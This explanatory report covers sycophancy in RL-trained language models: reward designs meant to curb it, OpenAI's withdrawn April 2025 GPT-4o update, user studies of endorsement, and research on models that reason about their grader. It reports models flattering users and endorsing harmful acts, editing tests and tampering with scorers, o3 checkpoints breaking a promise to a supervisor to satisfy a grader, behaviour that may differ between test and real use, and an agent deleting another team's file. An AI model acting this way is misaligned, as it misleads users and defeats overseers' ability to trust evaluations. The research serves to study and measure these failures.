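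In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used a GRPO reward with five terms, one of which was an agreement penalty for hedging and endorsing the user's stated opinion. The other terms rewarded answers that followed the evidence in the prompt and did not change when the user claimed authority. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without the penalty, it scored 0.287 for such agreement, compared with 0 when the penalty was included, while the other measures hardly changed. Before training, the model had scored 0 on factual questions and 0.07 on opinions, so the other four terms seem to have encouraged vague agreement, which the penalty prevented.

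However, the score uses the same formula as the penalty, so it would miss any agreement that the penalty missed. A separate test gives better evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the penalty was responsible. After training with all five terms, the Llama model's sycophancy rate when users suggested wrong answers fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, and four other models improved by similar amounts.

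An agreement detector may not be necessary. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) have a model answer the same true-or-false question many times and predict each time what share of the answers will be "true". An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common than predicted. If 60% of the answers are "true" and the predicted share was 40%, each "true" gets a reward of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and each "false" gets −0.41. The reward also includes a term for accurate predictions, and the benefit disappeared without it.

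Training on this reward made the model reverse fewer of its answers under pressure (4%, down from 23%) and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The training used no known correct answers or human preferences, but it took considerably more computation than methods that do. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with large groups, an honest answer has a higher expected reward than a sycophantic one. An honest answer here is one that matches the model's beliefs, so the method offers no protection when those beliefs include the user's mistake.

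## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published a brief account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and described what had changed in training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. Neither contains measurements, and OpenAI calls its explanation in the second an early assessment.

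The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

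According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Bloomberg reported that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them (*The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells the case).

### How one reward can weaken another

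OpenAI trained its updates by supervised fine-tuning, followed by RL with several reward signals. These rewarded answers that were correct, helpful and safe, that followed the company's published rules for model behaviour, and that users liked. Staff often tested small changes separately and then combined them. The April update combined changes to how user feedback was used, memory (what ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations) and the freshness of the training data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

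OpenAI believes these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The company doesn't say what the primary signal was or how much weight each signal had.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals, with weight w on user feedback and 1 − w on the primary signal. On prompts where the user is wrong, the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.5 lower than correcting ones, and user feedback scores them 1 higher. The reward tilt of the combination is then

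$$-0.5\,(1-w)+1\cdot w$$

For a policy that agrees 30% of the time before RL, with optimisation strength η = 2 and equal scores within each group of answers, the results are:

| Weight on user feedback | Combined reward tilt | Agreement after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 14% |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 22% |
| 0.33 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | 41% |

In the second row, the combined reward still favours correcting the user, and RL still makes the policy less sycophantic. But the resulting model agrees with mistaken users 22% of the time, compared with 14% for a model trained on the primary signal alone. Users who switched from the primary-signal model to this one would notice more agreement.

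Even a signal that rewards agreement and disagreement equally can have this effect. If user feedback had a tilt of zero and a weight of 0.5, the primary signal would count for half as much as before, so the combined tilt would be −0.25 and the policy would agree 21% of the time.

The nominal weights can also be misleading, because a signal influences the policy in proportion to its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores over the policy's answers. With weights of 0.8 for the primary signal and 0.2 for user feedback, user feedback would have three-quarters of the primary signal's influence if its scores were spread three times as widely.

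Testing the changes one at a time could have hidden the problem. Suppose each of three changes multiplies the odds that the model agrees with the user by 1.5. Each alone raises the rate of agreement from 10% to 14%, which a tester might overlook, but all three together raise it to 27%. OpenAI says that the changes looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem when combined.

The thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause. OpenAI published no experiment that removed them and kept the other changes. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes memory a plausible contributor: according to MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, earlier conversations with a user made four of five models more agreeable, and a stored profile of the user had the largest effect. The new training data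 could also have contributed, since supervised fine-tuning contributed to sycophancy in personal advice in the open models that Yang and colleagues tested.

### Why testing missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on checks by staff and an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so a model that encouraged a well-meaning user's bad decision would pass them.

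In the A/B test, thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that users liked the model. This was weak evidence of quality, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good thumbs ratings and then tested it with the same kind of rating. The average rating may also rise because most people find a warmer tone slightly more pleasant, even if a few people in distress receive dangerous encouragement.

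Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. These testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, so they could judge the model by more than whether they enjoyed using it. They also had less reason than ordinary users to want the model to take their side, though this is an inference, not an explanation OpenAI gives. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

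OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It promised to:

- treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release
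- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The first of these directly addresses the decision that went wrong in April. In its earlier account, OpenAI had instead emphasised that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when users come to regret bad advice, but not when they never find out it was bad. A user who ends a friendship on a chatbot's encouragement, for example, may remain satisfied with the chatbot. OpenAI did not say in either account that it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

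### A change of target

The GPT-4o case doesn't clearly count as over-optimisation, because OpenAI changed the proxy itself. In the worked example, every row has the same optimisation strength, and the extra agreement comes entirely from the new signal. Optimisation strength still determines how much damage a bad target does. At η = 0.2 instead of 2, agreement in the last row of the table would rise only from 30% to 31%.

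It is also unclear how much a reward model's errors were to blame. OpenAI presumably trained a reward model to predict the ratings, although it doesn't say so. Such a model would have learned from answers by earlier versions of ChatGPT. It might have learned that people like a little extra warmth and wrongly extended the pattern to extreme flattery.

The A/B test is evidence that this was not the whole problem. Participants rated the updated model's answers and seemed to like them. If so, the reward had predicted people's immediate reactions fairly well, and the trouble was that those reactions are a poor measure of good advice. Retraining the reward model on ratings of the updated model's answers would not have corrected that.

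Many users complained about the model after its release, although users in the test had seemed to like it. The complaints may have come from different people, or people may enjoy flattery in a single answer but object once they recognise a pattern. It isn't clear from OpenAI's accounts which explanation is right.

### What people reward in the moment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often models side with users and how people respond. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. A language model judged whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

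The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which could mean a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 requests for advice, the human rate was 39% and the reported difference was 48%, which would put the models at about 58% if the difference is relative and 87% if it is in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which suggests percentage points.

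Two other sets of prompts are easier to interpret. The first came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had blamed the poster in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of them. The second set described harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. Both percentages exclude answers that took no explicit position.

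Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Endorsement raised people's belief that they were in the right by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. It lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by 10% to 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

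Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. A thumbs rating would measure this preference but not the effect on the dispute. Cheng and colleagues think training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they did not train any models to test this.

Their experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so they don't show that people want as much agreement as possible. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested something closer to that in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. About 1,500 people made decisions about money, fairness and public policy, some after talking to a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. With ordinary instructions, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning, compared with 77%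 when it was instructed to make users feel confident in that leaning.

Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this last difference could be due to chance. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation people like best. If so, a company that follows its users' preferences would keep sycophancy near its present level.

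The effects on behaviour were also milder than in the *Science* study. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of 249 surveyed experts had expected it to push them apart. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect in either direction. Its arguments were one-sided, but people may have learned something from them and discounted the rest. Dividing a few dollars with a stranger is also less personal than quarrelling with a friend, and people may find it harder to discount agreement about their own conduct.

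### Whether sycophancy has fallen

The best evidence that sycophancy has declined concerns ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) simulated long conversations with users in risky situations and found less sycophancy in ChatGPT with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. Klem and Peters (2026) report in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that the average intensity fell from 1.66 to 0.78. GPT-5 still showed substantial levels of other harmful behaviour.

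Across the industry, the trend depends on the kind of sycophancy. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 published experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had largely disappeared, with no more than a fifth of the original effect remaining. Newer models rarely abandon a correct answer just because the user challenges it, whereas GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 did so when Sharma and colleagues asked them "Are you sure?" But the tendency to praise work more when the user likes it has grown stronger.

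Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and this one-sidedness has not changed significantly since 2024. Developers can train a model to keep a correct answer by checking it against an answer key, but no such key exists for praise or personal advice, which may be why sycophancy has lasted longer in those areas.

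Most of these tests reached the models through an API, the interface that programmers use, and ordinary users may get different answers. Klem and Peters sent the same Reddit disputes to four products through the API and through the consumer website. They counted answers that validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's framing or sided with whichever party was asking:

| Model | API | Consumer website |
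|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic on the website than through the API. The companies' system prompts may encourage warmth on the website, but the experiment couldn't identify the cause. Some of the behaviour counted as sycophancy is ordinary tact. Siding with both parties to the same dispute is harder to excuse, and ChatGPT did so 24 percentage points more often on the website than through the API. DeepSeek did so less often on the website, in 43% of disputes compared with 82% through the API.

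Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Klem and Peters cite a case in which Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of factual agreement and the least on a test of personal advice. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the confusion to the word "sycophancy", which researchers apply to agreeing with false claims, praising excessively and withholding criticism.

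*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave four leading models and two smaller open ones information that conflicted with their answers, either from the user or from a trustworthy source such as a textbook or a tool result. The models that changed their answers less often for users also tended to change them less often for trustworthy sources. Some of the apparent fall in sycophancy scores may therefore reflect stubbornness, which would also lower the score on a test where the user only makes false claims.

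## Models that reason about what the grader rewards

A model can also do well on a sycophancy test because it has worked out what the test rewards. None of the explanations of over-optimisation so far requires the policy to know anything about its reward model. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not the policy represents why they score well. A more capable model might instead learn a general strategy of inferring what will score well and then doing it.

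In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a way to measure this tendency. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The *grader* can be a reward model during training, the scoring program of a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. A belief here is a learned claim that affects what the model does.

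In one selected example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

### Reward-seeking without hacking, and hacking without reward-seeking

Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, whereas reward-seeking concerns what the behaviour depends on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account for OpenAI's research blog, explains why neither implies the other. A model might learn to mark difficult software tests as "skip" because this has always raised its score, without representing a grader. The policy that wrote nearly every Reddit summary to the same template may have hacked its reward in this simple way. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes that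 good behaviour earns the reward.

Training can't easily remove reward-seeking from a model that behaves well. If a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as one that simply does what its developers intend, both earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favour either.

Reading a model's written reasoning reveals only some of its reward-seeking. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any such reasoning. Telling a model what its grader likes doesn't work well as a way to detect reward-seeking either, because the model may realise it is being tested. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the user's preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice.

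### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them to predict the text of thousands of documents about a fictional world. A language model wrote these documents, which included articles, memos and training manuals. They described what a grader rewarded but never showed an AI model acting on that information, because the models under test might have copied the behaviour.

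The beliefs mostly concerned harmless choices of programming style. One was whether to build a Python list with a one-line *comprehension* or a longer *for-loop*. The other two were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors or stop when one occurs.

In early trials, they taught each model about one authority's taste at a time, and the results were hard to interpret. A model that had learned that graders like comprehensions might use more of them to please the grader, or because it inferred that users would like them too. The final method sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another authority D prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

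$$\text{grader gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is then 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. If the original model already tended to use comprehensions, both copies would use them more often, and this tendency would largely cancel out.

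The other authorities were the users of AI programming tools, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law. The law served as a control, because a model has little reason to take it into account when writing code. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each of its two authorities.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the training to please users seems to have been the least successful of the three. Something in the documents may also have made the grader's wishes more persuasive.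 Because every version learned from the same documents, differences between versions are better evidence than the size of any single gap.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks in a way that taught them to cheat by editing the tests instead of solving the problems. On comprehensions, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned, so at least in gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating seems to have produced a broader tendency to please the grader.

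### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, or saved versions of the model, from early to late in one training run of o3. This run used RL to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of beliefs. They tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

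Averaged over all 14, the grader gap grew during training, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely become more responsive to any authority described in the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

The result was less uniform on individual sets of tasks. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first:

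| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| Coding with a promise | >0.99 | 0.99 | >0.99 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.17 | 0.89 | >0.99 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 14 sets | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |

These probabilities account for the limited number of answers sampled from each copy, but not for chance differences between fine-tuning runs. The researchers made only one copy for each setting. When they repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, the rates varied by only four to six points. The five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the true variation is probably larger.

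A more serious alternative explanation is that later checkpoints were better at recalling the documents while they worked, and they did mention the information more often in their reasoning. When the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's answers, too few for a strong check. Better recall also doesn't explain why a model that has learned both authorities' wishes would increasingly choose the grader's.

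### A promise kept for the grader

The choice of quotation marks has no moral importance, so another experiment tested honesty. In one programming task, the model needed a restricted file-editing tool. To get the necessary permission, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It could then keep its promise and fail, or break it and finish the task.

One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

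| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the difference was also small early in training and large later.

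In both conditions, the late checkpoint mostly did what the grader rewarded. The 9% is the notable figure because the model became honest when it learned from the documents that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also described a leadership that preferred finished tasks. The 87% doesn't mean that the documents made the model dishonest, because it had broken the promise about as often before it read them.

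In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership would treat a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run software tests, which would fail if the checkpoint gave up. The checkpoint used the tool even though it had promised not to.

### The policy's own model of the reward

In the earlier experiments, the reward model influenced the policy by changing the policy's weights during training. A reward-seeking policy adds another kind of coupling because it also has its own estimate of the reward, r̂, and its behaviour can change when that estimate does. As a simplification, such a policy acts like the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, with r̂ in place of the real reward.

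While r̂ matches the reward used in training, this policy's answers don't distinguish it from an ordinary policy. If the model later comes to believe that a different grader is scoring it, r̂ changes and so do its answers, without further training on rewards.

A model that behaves well under one grader may therefore not do so under another. Suppose the late checkpoint broke 9% of its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and 87% when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. If it believed the grader rewarded honesty in 90% of test conversations but only 20% of real ones, and finishing in the rest, it would break 17% of its promises in testing and 71% in use. These shares are invented, but they show how an accurate test could be a poor guide to behaviour in use.

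The usual remedies may also work less well. Retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons corrects its errors, but a reward-seeking policy might learn only what the new grader rewards. A penalty for agreeing with mistaken users could teach the policy to correct them only where it expects the penalty. A policy that represents its grader also meets one of the requirements for manipulating it deliberately, as in adversarial Goodhart. The o3 experiments didn't test any of these possibilities.

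### One run, without safety training

The o3 checkpoints differ from a chatbot trained with RLHF. They had no safety training, and such training might have made their honesty depend less on the grader. Their training mainly rewarded capability, using methods such as automatic code checks rather than scores from a model of human preference. A grader that runs software tests is also easier to reason about than one that imitates thousands of raters. The study therefore gives only indirect evidence about the reward models used in RLHF, though gpt-oss-120b, a finished and released model, also tended to favour what the grader rewards.

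The rising trend comes from a single training run. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, whose developer has published versions from before and after RL with automatically checked answers, but did not reproduce the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, perhaps because its training differed from o3's. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents and training settings to work, and warned that a null result on a new model could come from an unsuitable set-up.

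The method may also stop working as models improve. It relies on the model accepting false documents as true, and a more capable model might recognise them as planted. Most of the tasks were short, and the models recalled the planted information less reliably in more complex ones.

### Unspoken awareness and visible cheating

Models can also represent their graders internally without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues describe two findings by Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were not, and suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned.

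These findings concern awareness of a grader, which a model could have without siding with the grader against its users or developers.

Recent models differ greatly in how often they cheat when they work as agents. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Cheating included tampering with the scorer and overstepping limits. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

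A low rate of reward hacking in these figures is good for users, but it doesn't show whether the model would behave as well if it expected a different grader. Apollo Research raises the same doubt about the general fall in visible misbehaviour, which could mean that models are becoming aligned or that they are getting better at pleasing their graders. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. To tell whether a model is aligned or pleasing its grader, researchers would have to change what it believes about the grader and measure the cheating rate again.
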